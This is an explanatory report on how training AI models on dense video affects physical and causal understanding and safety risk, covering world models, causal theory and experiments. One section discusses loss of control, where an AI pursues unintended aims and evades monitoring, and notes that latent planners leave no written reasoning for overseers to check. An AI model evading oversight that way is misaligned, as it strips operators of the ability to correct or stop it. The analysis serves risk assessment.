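# Safety implications of training AI models on dense video of the physical world

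## What dense video training is and why it might change AI risk

Dense video training means training an AI model on footage sampled at or near its full frame rate, so that the model receives the motion and the moments when objects touch, as well as the scenes before and after. Developers of robots, self-driving cars and video generators already train on very large amounts of video, and some language model developers have begun to. They hope that models will learn how objects, people and machines behave. Dense video training matters for AI safety if it gives models physical and causal understanding they would otherwise lack, and if that understanding changes the risks they pose in planning, robotics, surveillance and war.

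Training on dense video could change AI risk because models learn usable regularities of motion from video, which makes it easier to build systems that act in physical space. But ordinary footage doesn't record the actions behind what it shows, so developers still need a smaller set of recordings from robots, vehicles and human hands before a model can plan. For general-purpose models, it is still largely unknown whether dense video helps more than simply adding more images. Any change in risk will probably appear first in moving machines and surveillance systems. A change in the risk of an AI system escaping human control is more speculative.

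### From a clip to a training example

Software first cuts each frame into small square patches, and an encoder (a neural network that turns images into lists of numbers) converts the patches into visual tokens, the units in which a model takes in video. The training program then hides part of the clip, has the model predict the hidden part, and adjusts the model to reduce the error. Nobody has to label the footage, because it already contains the right answer. Meta's video model V-JEPA 2 (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) uses blocks two frames deep and 16 pixels on a side, so a clip of 16 frames at 256 by 256 pixels becomes 2,048 tokens.

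A captioned image gives a model much less information than dense video. It pairs one frame with a sentence, perhaps "a glass falls off a table", and leaves out how fast the glass falls and what the impact does to it. Clips sampled at long intervals leave out similar details. A glass takes about 0.4 seconds to fall from a table. At 30 frames a second, a common rate for cameras, the fall fills about a dozen frames, enough to show the glass speeding up. At four frames a second, it fills one or two. At one frame every five seconds, more than nine in ten falls happen entirely between frames, and the model gets only a glass on a table followed by broken glass on the floor.

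By this standard, much current video training is not dense. *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video* (Hwang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) sampled one frame every five seconds, and *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) sampled one frame a second. V-JEPA 2's longest training clips spread 64 frames over 16 seconds, or four frames a second. The reason is probably that denser sampling takes much more compute. The totals that Hwang and colleagues report imply about 576 tokens per frame, so a minute of video is roughly 7,000 tokens at their sampling rate and more than a million at 30 frames a second. Results from such models are evidence about video training in general, but only indirect evidence about dense video.

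### Three training routes

The first route is to generate pixels. NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes a family of models for robots and vehicles whose video generator learns this way. A compressor shrinks each clip fourfold in time and 32-fold in height and width. The training program adds random noise to the compressed clip, and the network learns to remove it, guided by a detailed caption and in some cases by the clip's opening frames. The trained network can then produce new video from pure noise. NVIDIA prepared 347.7 million clips from 3 billion source videos for the first stage. NVIDIA's engineers say video alone teaches the generator to extrapolate likely motion, but the same opening scene could develop differently depending on the robot's commands or the vehicle's steering. They therefore later add 61,300 hours of action-labelled data, which pairs video with a record of the movement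 behind it. About two-thirds of this data comes from head-mounted cameras on people working with their hands. It makes the model action-conditioned, meaning that the model can take a proposed action as input and predict what follows.

In latent prediction, the model predicts a compressed internal description of the hidden part of a clip instead of its pixels. In V-JEPA 2, an encoder *E* processes a clip *x* with blocks missing. A predictor *P* uses the result, plus markers *m* for the positions of the gaps, to predict the description that a slowly updated copy of the encoder, *E′*, produces from the complete clip *y*. Training minimises the absolute difference |*P*(*m*, *E*(*x*)) − *E′*(*y*)| over the missing blocks. Because the target is a description, the model can track a moving object while ignoring unpredictable details, such as the exact position of every blade of grass. Yann LeCun,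 the AI pioneer behind this design, holds that reconstructing pixels wastes a model's capacity. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) argues in response that reconstruction is a good way to find out what a compressed description has lost, and that only tests can settle how much it matters. Latent prediction does not solve the problem of actions. After more than a million hours of video, V-JEPA 2's predictions still did not directly account for what an agent might do, and Assran and colleagues added a second training stage on under 62 hours of robot recordings before using it to control a robot arm.

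A language model can also be trained on raw video. Hwang and colleagues took Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model already trained on text, and trained it further on 7 million video clips without captions. The model predicts each visual token from the ones before it, much as it had earlier predicted words. The error is one minus the cosine of the angle between the predicted and actual tokens, so it is zero when the two point in the same direction. Tong and colleagues instead trained a model from scratch on both text and video, so that earlier text training could not affect the results. They found that raw video did little harm to the model's language ability. This approach matters most for general-purpose AI, because the model that learns from the video is the same one that reads, writes and answers questions. Most current systems instead learn from video mainly through captions or questions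 attached to a few sampled frames.

### World models: the idea and its varieties

Much of this work is described as research on world models, which predict how an environment will change, often in response to an action. The idea predates the term "artificial intelligence". In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that people carry a "small-scale model" of reality in their heads and try out actions on it before acting. Around 1990 Richard Sutton's Dyna system applied this idea to machine learning, with an agent that learns a model from experience and plans with it. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber brought the idea into deep learning in 2018. 冀 (2026), in *世界模型*, a survey of the field for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes their central device as a "dream", a virtual environment that the agent generates and can practise in without making every mistake in the real game.

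Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn by trial and error, formalizes this idea. The world is in some state *s*, which the agent only partly observes. The agent takes an action *a*, the world moves to a new state *s′* with probability *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), and the agent receives an observation *o* that depends on the new state. Passive video, meaning recordings with no record of the actions or forces that produced what is seen, supplies only a sequence of observations. A model can learn from it which observations tend to follow others, but to plan, it must also know what would follow if it took action *a*. LeCun's definition of a world model emphasizes this ability. ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) quotes him as saying that a world model lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions."

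Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and founder of the company World Labs, used the same loop to sort the field in June 2026. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) divides it by output:

- Renderers output observations, in the form of pixels for people to look at. A text-to-video model is a renderer, and its aerial view of a city can look perfect while the streets below would make no sense to a driver.
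- Simulators output state, meaning geometry and physics on which another program can compute.
- Planners output actions. Given an observation and a goal, they determine what a robot or vehicle should do next.

Li considers renderers the most mature and planners the least. The data explain part of the difference, since renderers can draw on the whole of internet video while the other two run short of 3D models and robot demonstrations. The boundaries are also giving way. World Labs counts Google's Genie 3 as a renderer although users can move around in its scenes, and Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026), in *Genie 4*, present its successor as real-time interactive world simulation. Li's essay makes simulation the linchpin of the whole field, a ranking that deserves some discount because World Labs was building a product in that category. (The company has since announced that it is joining the chipmaker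 AMD, according to World Labs' *Research & Insights*.)

The Shanghai laboratory makes the more basic objection that the taxonomy classifies models by their outputs and doesn't show what they have learned. A single internal model could produce pixels, states or actions depending on what a user asks for. A system's output determines what harm it can do today, but its internal model also matters for safety because it determines how much work it would take to turn a harmless renderer into a planner.

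### The safety argument in four links

The case for thinking that dense video training changes AI risk rests on four claims, and it fails if any one of them does.

1. Dense video teaches models physical and causal knowledge.
2. Text, still images and sparsely sampled clips do not already supply that knowledge.
3. The knowledge carries over to acting, watching or planning.
4. The gain changes which harms are feasible, cheap or hard to detect.

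*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* lists regularities that a model could learn from everyday video: objects persist when out of sight, solid bodies keep their shape, joints and objects move only in certain ways, and events cause further events. The paper also says that these regularities remain implicit in the pixels unless training extracts them, and a model may score well on prediction by learning something shallower. If glasses near the edge of a table usually fall in the training clips, a model can learn that association without representing weight or support. It might then predict the fall correctly but still be wrong about the causal question of what a push would do.

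It is easier to overlook the claim that dense video teaches things other data do not. Language models have already been trained on physics textbooks, repair manuals and accident reports. Tong and colleagues call text a "lossy compression of reality" and compare language models to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who know only shadows, but this analogy does not measure how much text leaves out. In the study by Hwang and colleagues, video training raised scores on still-image tests by 5.1 points on average and on video tests by only 2.9, which makes it harder to credit the gains to motion. The results leave open whether denser sampling would help, and whether the gains came from the order of the frames or just from more exposure to visual tokens. Shuffling the frames would be one way to test whether order matters.

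The evidence for transfer to action is stronger. When Tong and colleagues trained models to predict what a moving robot would see next, adding plain video reduced errors in planned routes more than adding the same amount of text, captioned images or further navigation data. Planning still needs some action-labelled data, which *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), calls the scarcest input in the field. Monitoring people may not need such data, because a system that recognises what people are doing in a camera feed doesn't have to choose actions. It could learn much of what it needs from passive video. Developers already train models for this kind of task. The fine-tuning data for *Cosmos 3* include 5.6 million hand-drawn boxes around people and a thousand surveillance clips for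 spotting tailgating.

A real gain in capability may not make a system more dangerous. That depends on how the gain changes the system's risk profile, which is the set of harms it makes possible together with their likelihood, cost and detectability. The change should be measured against what people can already do with human drone pilots, hand-built simulators and ordinary camera software. Some effects would reduce risk. A robot that predicts collisions better should cause fewer of them, and Zhang and colleagues note that simulated roads could let car developers film fewer real ones.

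### The harms at stake

Misuse covers cases where someone intends the harm. A model that can steer aid through a disaster zone can also steer a weapon through the same terrain, and Zhang and colleagues expect cheaper autonomous systems to put military advantage within reach of actors with fewer resources. They also worry about what models could infer from surveillance. A model fed by a city's sensors could continuously track where people are and infer home routines, relationships or health-related behaviour that nobody had labelled.

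Accidents can happen without ill will. In Stanford HAI's *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge*, executive director Russell Wald contrasts the information risks of language models, such as misinformation and bias, with errors that can injure or kill when a model guides a robot or a vehicle. The contrast is slightly overstated, since language models can also give dangerous advice, but a person usually decides whether to act on it. A learned simulator adds another risk. If it understates how easily cars skid in rain, a vehicle trained in it may learn to drive too fast, and will then pass a safety test run in the same simulator.

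Loss of control means that an AI system pursues aims its operators did not intend and that they can no longer correct or stop it. The HAI brief does not discuss this possibility. One obstacle to it is that a system that works only in text and code depends on people for anything physical, including the upkeep of its own hardware. Video training would weaken that obstacle if it enabled the system to plan physical work for machines to do. Even then, loss of control would follow only if the system also had unintended aims, access to capable robots, and a way to evade monitoring.

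Human oversight may also become harder. Overseers of language-model agents can often read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, but a system that plans by latent prediction can do so without writing anything. The robot version of V-JEPA 2, for example, searches for the actions whose predicted outcome is numerically closest to an encoded picture of the goal, which leaves no text for a monitor to check. Planners that generate pixels could be somewhat easier to supervise, because they produce a video of the predicted outcome. Zhang and colleagues warn that in military settings, events may also move too fast for human oversight to matter.

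## What theory says about learning causes by watching

Theorists of causation have long studied whether a learner can tell what an action would cause just by watching. They have found that observation alone is not generally enough, although video carries more causal information than most observational data.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels:

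- Association concerns what seeing one thing implies about another. In symbols it is *P*(*y* | *x*), the probability of *y* among the cases where *x* happens to hold.
- Intervention concerns what would follow if someone set *x*. Pearl writes this as *P*(*y* | do(*x*)), where "do" means that something outside the system fixes *x* and so cuts it off from its usual causes.
- Counterfactuals concern what would have happened, in a case that has already turned out one way, had *x* been different.

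Suppose it rains on 30% of days, umbrellas are open on 90% of rainy days and 5% of dry ones, and roads are wet exactly when it rains. Umbrellas are then open on 30.5% of days (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05), and it rains while umbrellas are open on 27% of days. If you see an open umbrella, the chance that the road is wet is 0.27/0.305, or about 0.89. If you open one yourself, the chance stays at 0.30, because your decision is unrelated to the weather.

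Collecting more of the same records would not help. In an imaginary second world, umbrellas open at random on 30.5% of days and cause rain, which falls on 88.5% of umbrella days and 4.3% of the others. A table of umbrellas, rain and wet roads would look the same in both worlds, but in the second, opening an umbrella would raise the chance of a wet road to 0.89. People dismiss the second world at once because they know things that aren't in the table.

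Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, prove that this predicament is normal. They describe a system by a set of equations, each of which determines one variable from its causes and some random background factors. For almost all such systems, data from one level of Pearl's hierarchy leave some questions at the next level open. "Almost all" means that a system drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. Between association and intervention there are no exceptions, because for every system there is another that matches it on every observation but differs from it on the effect of some action.

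Bareinboim and colleagues stress that causal inference is still possible under the theorem, since modest assumptions about a system's structure often let someone work out effects from observations. Anyone who knows the mechanism, as physicists know Newtonian mechanics, can calculate what an action would do. A video model whose design favours simple physical explanations might find the right mechanism. The theorem rules out only a guarantee that the data alone will lead it to that mechanism.

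### What video adds, and what it leaves out

Video shows the order of events, which rules out umbrellas as the cause of rain when the rain comes first. It also shows contact. If a glass starts to slide just as a hand reaches it, the hand probably pushed it, and only dense sampling reliably separates the touch from the slide. Order can still mislead, because people who see dark clouds may open their umbrellas before the road gets wet. Bareinboim and colleagues build some of their rival systems by tracing every variable to one hidden factor, and such a system is compatible with any order of events.

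A better argument for video is that it records people and machines intervening, as when they push, pour, drop or steer things. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that the data in a scientific paper are still experimental data for someone who reads the paper instead of running the experiment. The same should hold for footage of an experiment.

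Most people on film are not experimenting, though. They choose actions to suit the situation, and the more skilled they are, the more misleading the record can be. Bareinboim and colleagues work through a medical example in which doctors give a drug mainly to patients with a symptom that marks natural resistance to the disease. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the rest. Among patients who take it, 74% survive, against 32% of those who don't, so the drug looks effective. Yet only 25% would survive if everyone took it, and 40% would if no one did. Footage of waiters could mislead in the same way. Waiters carry brimming mugs slowly, so if the footage doesn't show how full the mugs are, slow walking will seem to go with spills. Footage of a toddler who knocks over cups regardless of how full they are is better evidence.

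Video also doesn't show some physical quantities directly. When someone pushes a crate of mass *m* with force *F* across a level floor, it accelerates at *F*/*m* − *μg*, where *μ* is the friction coefficient and *g* is gravity. Doubling both the mass and the force leaves the footage unchanged. A model can infer the friction from the crate's deceleration, *μg*, once the person lets go, and it can infer the ratio of two masses from a collision. But the absolute weight, which a robot needs to choose a motor command, has to come from a known force or from a guess based on how such crates usually behave. Intention is hidden too, since a hand moving towards a shelf may be reaching for a cup or breaking a fall. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) adds that passive video leaves the meaning of actions and the true frequency of outcomes undetermined,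 and concludes that better world models need interventions as well as more clips.

Even when every action is recorded, learning what actions cause requires an assumption. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026), which studies planning with action-conditioned video models, assumes that the outcome usually seen after an action is the same as the outcome of choosing it. This holds if nothing unrecorded influences both the choice and the result. It fails for the doctors above if the data omit the symptom that guided them.

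### What capable agents must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024) of Google DeepMind prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent which keeps making near-optimal decisions when its environment changes must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. In the proof, an experimenter varies the mixture of changes until the agent's preferred decision flips, then uses the flipping points to work out how the variables depend on one another. If the agent falls slightly short of the best possible performance, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the shortfall.

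The result depends on demanding assumptions. The agent must cope with changes to every variable in the environment and know which change has occurred. Its decision must not affect the variables that determine its score, just as a diagnosis does not alter the disease. A robot arm breaks this last condition whenever it moves something, but a follow-up cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) extends the result to such tasks.

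The result implies that a video-trained system that stayed competent across all those changes would have to contain a causal model, whatever data it had learned from. It does not show that video training produces such competence. Richens and Everitt note that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not determine. Combined with the hierarchy theorem, this means that passive video alone cannot guarantee a robust agent.

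A later theorem concerns new goals instead of new environments. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent in a world with finitely many states, all visible to it, with fixed rules and a route from any state to any other. The agent can pursue goals made of up to *n* successive sub-goals, and its chance of success falls short of the best achievable by at most a fraction *δ*. Its choices alone then reveal the probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

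√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

For a transition with even odds and a *δ* of 0.1, the bound is about 0.75 when *n* is 2, which is too loose to be useful, but it falls to 0.11 at 51 sub-goals and 0.05 at 201. The method estimates transition probabilities by offering the agent a choice between two goals and observing which it pursues, since a competent agent picks the one it is more likely to achieve. This doesn't work for an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action, because its choices carry no information about these probabilities. Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a random world of 20 states and 5 actions, and recovered the transitions with low average error even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

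None of this applies directly to a model that only predicts video, since it has no goals and makes no choices. The agents in the experiment had also learned from recordings of randomly chosen actions, information that passive video lacks. A camera also never shows the full state of the world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that observe only part of that state.

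Richens and colleagues show that handling new goals in a familiar environment requires strictly less causal knowledge than handling new environments. Together, the two theorems mean that safety testers can't assume a household robot will cope in a kitchen where something important works differently just because it carries out every request in the developer's test kitchen.

### Imitating people who know what they are doing

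Lampinen and colleagues tested whether an agent could learn by imitation how to experiment. They generated systems of five variables, with different causal links in each episode. An expert program set each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to raise one chosen variable as high as possible. They trained the agent only to copy the expert's recorded moves. Variable D never influenced variable E in training but strongly influenced it in the test, and the agent had to discover this through its own experiments. It earned close to the best possible reward, and its choices matched the expert's better than they matched simple rules based on correlation.

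So passive data can teach a strategy for finding causes, and the internet has plenty of footage of people using one, such as mechanics swapping parts until an engine starts. But the agent still had to run its own tests on each new system, and follow-up experiments showed that observing the system was not enough. Its training data also listed every move the expert made, which video does not. In a harder task with images, agents learned more readily when they also had to predict sentences explaining what each experiment had shown. If that carries over to video, narrated repair videos would be much more useful than silent ones.

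Imitation can also fail in a way that doesn't show up in recorded data. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive by copying a human, using images that include the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network can predict braking almost perfectly from the light. On the road, however, the network never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after braking begins. The network drives better if the dashboard is hidden.

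The driving example is an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in simple control tasks and video games. They also cite an earlier driving study set in the game *Grand Theft Auto V*. In that study, a network that also received the car's recent path predicted held-out expert actions better than one that didn't, but it drove only about half as far and needed more than twice as many takeovers. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) uses the name "copycat problem" for the common case in which an imitator relies on the previous action. Dense video probably makes this worse, because at 30 frames a second a driver's next action is nearly always the same as the last one, and the recent frames clearly show that last action.

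Causal confusion affects systems that choose actions, so it is not a reason to avoid learning to predict from video. But it does mean that a low error on recorded footage is poor evidence that a robot or vehicle is safe. De Haan and colleagues propose a remedy that is itself a form of intervention. They train one network that can choose actions based on any subset of the possible causes, then find the right subset by letting the network act or by asking an expert what to do in cases where the subsets lead to different actions.

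### Inferring the actions nobody recorded

If missing actions are the main obstacle, a model might be able to infer them. *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (Lachapelle, 2025) describes how latent-action methods try to do this in three stages. First, one network compresses the change between two successive frames into a short code, and a second network tries to rebuild the later frame from the earlier one and the code. The code is too small to hold a whole picture, so ideally it holds only the action. Next, the developers label all their video with these codes and train a model to predict which code comes next. Finally, they use a small set of action-labelled data to teach the model which motor command each code corresponds to.

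Lachapelle proves that a version of the first stage recovers the true actions under certain conditions. The same action in the same state must always have the same result, different actions must have different results, and the situations in which people take different actions must overlap. Without such restrictions, the method can easily predict the next frame without learning the actions. The code can contain the next frame itself, or, if the people on film always do the same thing in the same situation, the second network can predict the outcome without the code, which then carries no information. As with the doctors, skilled, consistent behaviour hides causes.

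Ordinary footage also contains many changes that the person being filmed didn't cause. *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (Zhang, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified linear version of the method and shows that the code captures whatever varies most, whether that is the person's hand, a passer-by or a shaking camera. In its simulations, the code picked up the action first when outside changes were half as large as the agent's own, and the outside changes first when they were twice as large. Adding true action labels to 1% of the data fixed this. That is encouraging, but real networks are not linear and real scenes are messier, so the share needed in practice could differ. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026) also finds that outside changes leak into the code, and attributes the size of the leak mainly to how the model represents images. This lends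 some support to latent prediction, which can drop irrelevant detail before inferring any action.

Even clean footage can leave the cause of an event ambiguous. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (Schur, 2026) gives the example of a television that changes channel on video. Either someone off camera has a remote control or the set is faulty, and the recording fits both explanations. Schur proves that a single stream of observations cannot in general distinguish them, but that recordings of many people can. If the channel changes equally often for every viewer, the set is probably faulty; if it changes more often for some viewers than for others, they are probably pressing buttons. The proof requires labels showing who is in each recording, at least as many people as there are possible actions, and sufficiently varied habits among them. It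 also requires that people differ only in what they choose to do. Internet video rarely meets that last condition, because cooks, for example, also have different knives, stoves and kitchens. When all the conditions hold, the data determine everything except which inferred action corresponds to which real one, and a small amount of action-labelled data is enough to show that.

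## Experiments that vary the training data

Theory can show what video leaves undetermined, but finding out what a real network learns from its training clips takes experiments. Researchers train models on footage they control, then test them on cases they left out.

### Moving balls and copied cases

In 2024 OpenAI called scaling up video generators, such as its Sora model, "a promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world". Kang, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, tested this idea in a world simple enough that a model's predictions could be scored exactly. They wrote a two-dimensional simulator with three kinds of motion: a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, and a ball thrown sideways that falls under gravity. They trained video generation models from scratch on its output.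 A model receives the first three frames, which are enough to work out each ball's velocity, and generates the rest of the clip. Its error is the average difference between the balls' velocities in the generated video and in the simulator.

The models did almost perfectly on new clips with familiar sizes and speeds. For the ball at constant speed, the error fell from 0.022 with the smallest model trained on 30,000 videos to 0.012 with a model 14 times as large trained on 3 million. The simulator's own clips have an error of 0.010 when measured the same way, so the large model had almost no room to improve. On out-of-distribution clips, with sizes or speeds outside the training range, its error was 0.427, about 35 times as high. More data did not reliably reduce this error. As the training set grew from 30,000 to 300,000 videos, a mid-sized model's error fell from 0.433 to 0.328, but it rose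 to 0.358 with 3 million.

Scale did help with new combinations of familiar objects. In a busier simulator, balls, jars, bars and sticks fall and knock into one another. Each scene contains a red ball and four of eight kinds of object, which makes 70 combinations, and Kang and colleagues held back ten for testing. When the model was trained on six combinations, they judged 67% of its videos of those ten physically implausible. The share fell to 18% with 30 combinations and 10% with 60. For a smaller model trained on the same 60, it was 24%. Kang and colleagues conclude that developers should collect more varied combinations and not just more footage. Their experiment doesn't quite separate the two, because the number of videos rose tenfold along with the number of combinations.

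Other tests suggest that the models were copying the nearest training case. When Kang and colleagues trained a model only on fast balls and then gave it a slow one, the ball sped up. When they added mirror-image clips, so that fast balls moved in both directions, a slow ball heading right would sometimes reverse direction after the third frame. This breaks the laws of motion, but the closest training clip may have shown a ball heading left. The project page, *How Far is Video Generation from World Model?*, describes a similar test of appearance. After training on red balls and blue squares, a model given a blue ball turned it into a square. In general the models matched cases by colour first, then size, then velocity, and shape last, which is a poor order for a machine that has to avoid moving objects.

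Copying can still give accurate predictions if the training cases are close enough together. A model trained only on very slow and very fast balls shifted medium speeds towards one extreme or the other, but it filled narrower gaps correctly. With collisions, it predicted accurately even across large gaps in the data, as long as training cases surrounded them. A developer who can film the full range of normal conditions may therefore get a reliable predictor that has learned no general law. But accidents often happen at or beyond the edge of that range.

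Poor vision does not seem to explain the failures. When Kang and colleagues also gave the model the starting positions and velocities as numbers, its out-of-distribution errors rose slightly, and a description in words made them much worse. The way a model generates video may matter more. Kang's models generated all the frames of a clip together. *ViDecide* (2026) compares that method with generating one frame at a time, using models trained on small versions of two puzzles, one about pushing boxes and one about joining coloured dots. On puzzles larger than any in training, joint generation solved almost none, while frame-by-frame generation solved 32% to 51%. A box-pushing puzzle has a few exact rules, so frame-by-frame generation may not help with continuous motion, but the result shows that more video is not the only possible remedy for a failure to generalize.

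### Surprise at impossible events

Kang's models had to produce every pixel. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested latent prediction in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, using V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. Their method comes from research on infants, who tend to look longer at events that seem impossible. The test uses pairs of videos that match except that one breaks a physical rule. For example, a ball may roll behind a screen and never come out. The model takes in some frames and predicts the encoder's description of the frames that follow. Its surprise is the difference between that prediction and the encoder's description of the actual frames. The model is correct on a pair if its average surprise is higher for the impossible video, so guessing would score 50%.

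V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, a set of simulated scenes, but only 66% on a second simulated set and 62% on real footage. A model that predicts pixels and two language models that accept video did little better than an untrained network on the same tests. Garrido and colleagues credit latent prediction for the difference, but the pixel model was also trained on different footage, which could explain some of the gap. For most tests, they also used whichever number of earlier frames gave V-JEPA the best accuracy on each physical rule, so its scores are closer to its best performance than to its typical performance.

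Garrido and colleagues' experiments on training data are better controlled. They retrained the model on one source of video at a time and tested it on IntPhys. Short clips of simple hand movements left it near chance, clips of activities such as basketball did better, and tutorials on subjects such as cooking did best. The tutorials were also by far the largest collection, with 15 years of footage, so the researchers cut them to 128 hours and replayed those hours until the total amount of training was the same. The model still scored above 70% on every rule in the test. The exact training task also mattered little. Hiding random patches instead of large blocks lowered the score by about five points, and hiding the end of each clip, so that the model had to predict the future, lowered it slightly.

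V-JEPA did best on rules about single objects, such as the rule that objects don't vanish. It did not do significantly better than an untrained network on rules about contact (solid objects can't pass through each other, and a struck object moves). Garrido and colleagues suspect the frame rate is the cause, since the model trained on 5.33 frames a second. They also suggest that collisions may be too rare in the footage, or that a learner may have to handle objects to understand how they interact.

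Results on a harder test, IntPhys2, cast doubt on how much even the good scores mean. Its scenes have moving shadows, more natural obstructions and sometimes a moving camera, and people score 96% on it. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) compared four models on this test, including a V-JEPA model trained on 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three small children. That model scored 50%, and a V-JEPA 2 model trained on more than 1.7 million hours of video scored 52%. Garrido's 128-hour model, which had done well on IntPhys, scored 54%. The models differ in size as well as in data, but this matters little when all of them scored near chance. Whatever V-JEPA had learned about vanishing objects did not carry over to scenes with different lighting and camera work. Su and colleagues suspect that models also need a record of the viewer's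 own movements and actions.

### A lamp in an earthquake

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, come closer to testing dense video, because their clips run at 24 frames a second and the exact motion is known throughout. They took six pretrained video generators, including Wan 2.2 and a Cosmos 3 model, and trained them further on 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. They kept the original weights fixed and trained only a small set of added weights. Each model received the ceiling's movement as both video and numbers and had to generate the lamp's movement. The training rewarded only a match with the correct video and used no equations. Before this training, none of the six could produce a normal swing.

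The lamp obeys the equation

*θ*″ + 2*ζω θ*′ + *ω*² sin *θ* = −(*u*″/*L*) cos *θ*,

where *θ* is the angle of the rod, *u* is the displacement of the ceiling, *L* is the effective length of the pendulum and *ζ* is a small amount of damping. The natural frequency *ω* is √(*g*/*L*), with *g* for gravity. Li and colleagues tested whether the videos followed three of its consequences:

- Resonance means that the lamp swings most when the ceiling shakes near the lamp's natural frequency. All six models reproduced this, to within 6% of the correct size at the peak.
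- The rod is rigid, so the lamp has to move along a circle and rise as it swings out. Five models reproduced this. The sixth, SANA-Video 2.0, let the lamp stray from the circle on wider swings.
- Wide swings take longer than narrow ones. The period grows roughly in proportion to 1 + *θ*₀²/16, where *θ*₀ is the largest angle in radians, and a 60° swing takes 7.1% longer than a 10° one. The same five models reproduced this if they first received two seconds of correct motion.

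The lengthening of wide swings is the most impressive result, because it accounted for only 0.74% of the lamp's squared displacement in training. A model that failed to learn it would have had almost no extra training error.

Li and colleagues also tested the models by halving, replacing or stopping the shaking halfway through a clip, a kind of change that appeared in no training video. Wan, the most accurate model overall, followed 60 of 63 such changes closely. Four others followed between 53 and 63, and SANA followed 27. Unlike Kang's models, the better ones did not fall back on the nearest training case. When the lamp hung on a longer or shorter rod than any in training, Wan always swung it at a period outside the training range, longer for longer rods and shorter for shorter ones. The models based the period on the rod shown in the picture, even when the numbers they received gave the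 wrong length.

Pretraining seems to explain the contrast with Kang's results. Li and colleagues also trained two small models on the lamp videos alone. On clips like those in training, their error was about half of Wan's, and they too reproduced the longer wide swings after two seconds of correct motion. But they extrapolated to new rod lengths in no more than half of the trials. When a scene contained three lamps, they merged the lamps into one in the centre, where the lamp had been in every training video. All six pretrained models kept the lamps separate. This is good evidence that broad training helps a model apply what it learns from narrow footage. It is weaker evidence that video in particular helps, because the pretrained generators are also larger and were trained on captions.

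A model that had learned a law could still produce the wrong video. Given a single frame of a lamp held out at 60°, two of the models left it motionless at that angle in all 40 trials. Only Wan usually got the period right from one frame. Longer rollouts drifted. The models generate two seconds at a time and start each new stretch from their own last two seconds, so errors carry over. When Li and colleagues replaced those two seconds with correct frames, 61% to 76% of the horizontal error disappeared. How often a new stretch started also changed how quickly the swing died away, by up to a factor of two for Wan. A robot that plans with such a model should therefore check its predictions against the camera often.

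Wan also handled contact poorly. In an extension, it learned to predict an upright block that rocks during an earthquake and strikes the floor. The block should lose speed at each impact, but in Wan's rollouts it lost at most 31% of the correct amount. The compressor that shrinks the video had preserved the full loss of speed, so the information was available for the generator to learn. This makes it less likely that a higher frame rate alone would fix the collision problems that Garrido and colleagues found.

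Nearly all of this took place in simulation, with one object against a black background. Wan did animate a lamp from a real photograph so that it swung with the timing the equation predicts, but that is still far from real footage of a cluttered room. *PISA Experiments* (2025) reports that further training on simulated falling objects also improved a video generator's results on real drops, though less than in simulation. Such gains may also be narrow. *The Flip Test* (2026) finds that physics-specific training makes almost no difference when two nearly identical opening frames should lead to opposite outcomes.

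### Adding video to language models

For general-purpose AI, it matters more whether video teaches a model anything that text and images have not. Tong and colleagues trained one model from scratch on 520 billion text tokens and others on the same text plus about 520 billion visual tokens. They measured language ability by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better. The model trained with video did slightly better than the text-only model on web text like its training data, and slightly worse on a collection of notes that resembled it less. Captioned images harmed language ability more than video did, probably because captions are an unusual kind of writing. Since every model received the same text, the models with visual data were trained on about twice as much data in total. The result therefore shows that a model can train on video without losing much language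 ability, but it doesn't show that video is a better use of compute than more text.

The navigation experiment is more relevant to acting in the world. Each example gives the model four frames from a moving robot and a movement written as numbers, and the model predicts the view after the move. To plan a route, a program tries 120 sequences of movements at a time and looks for those whose predicted final view is most like the goal. Filling the second half of a 100-billion-token training set with plain video worked better than filling it with more navigation data. In another test, with 200 billion training tokens in total, a 1% share of navigation data worked about as well as larger shares. A model that has learned from general data may therefore need few recorded actions to plan a route.

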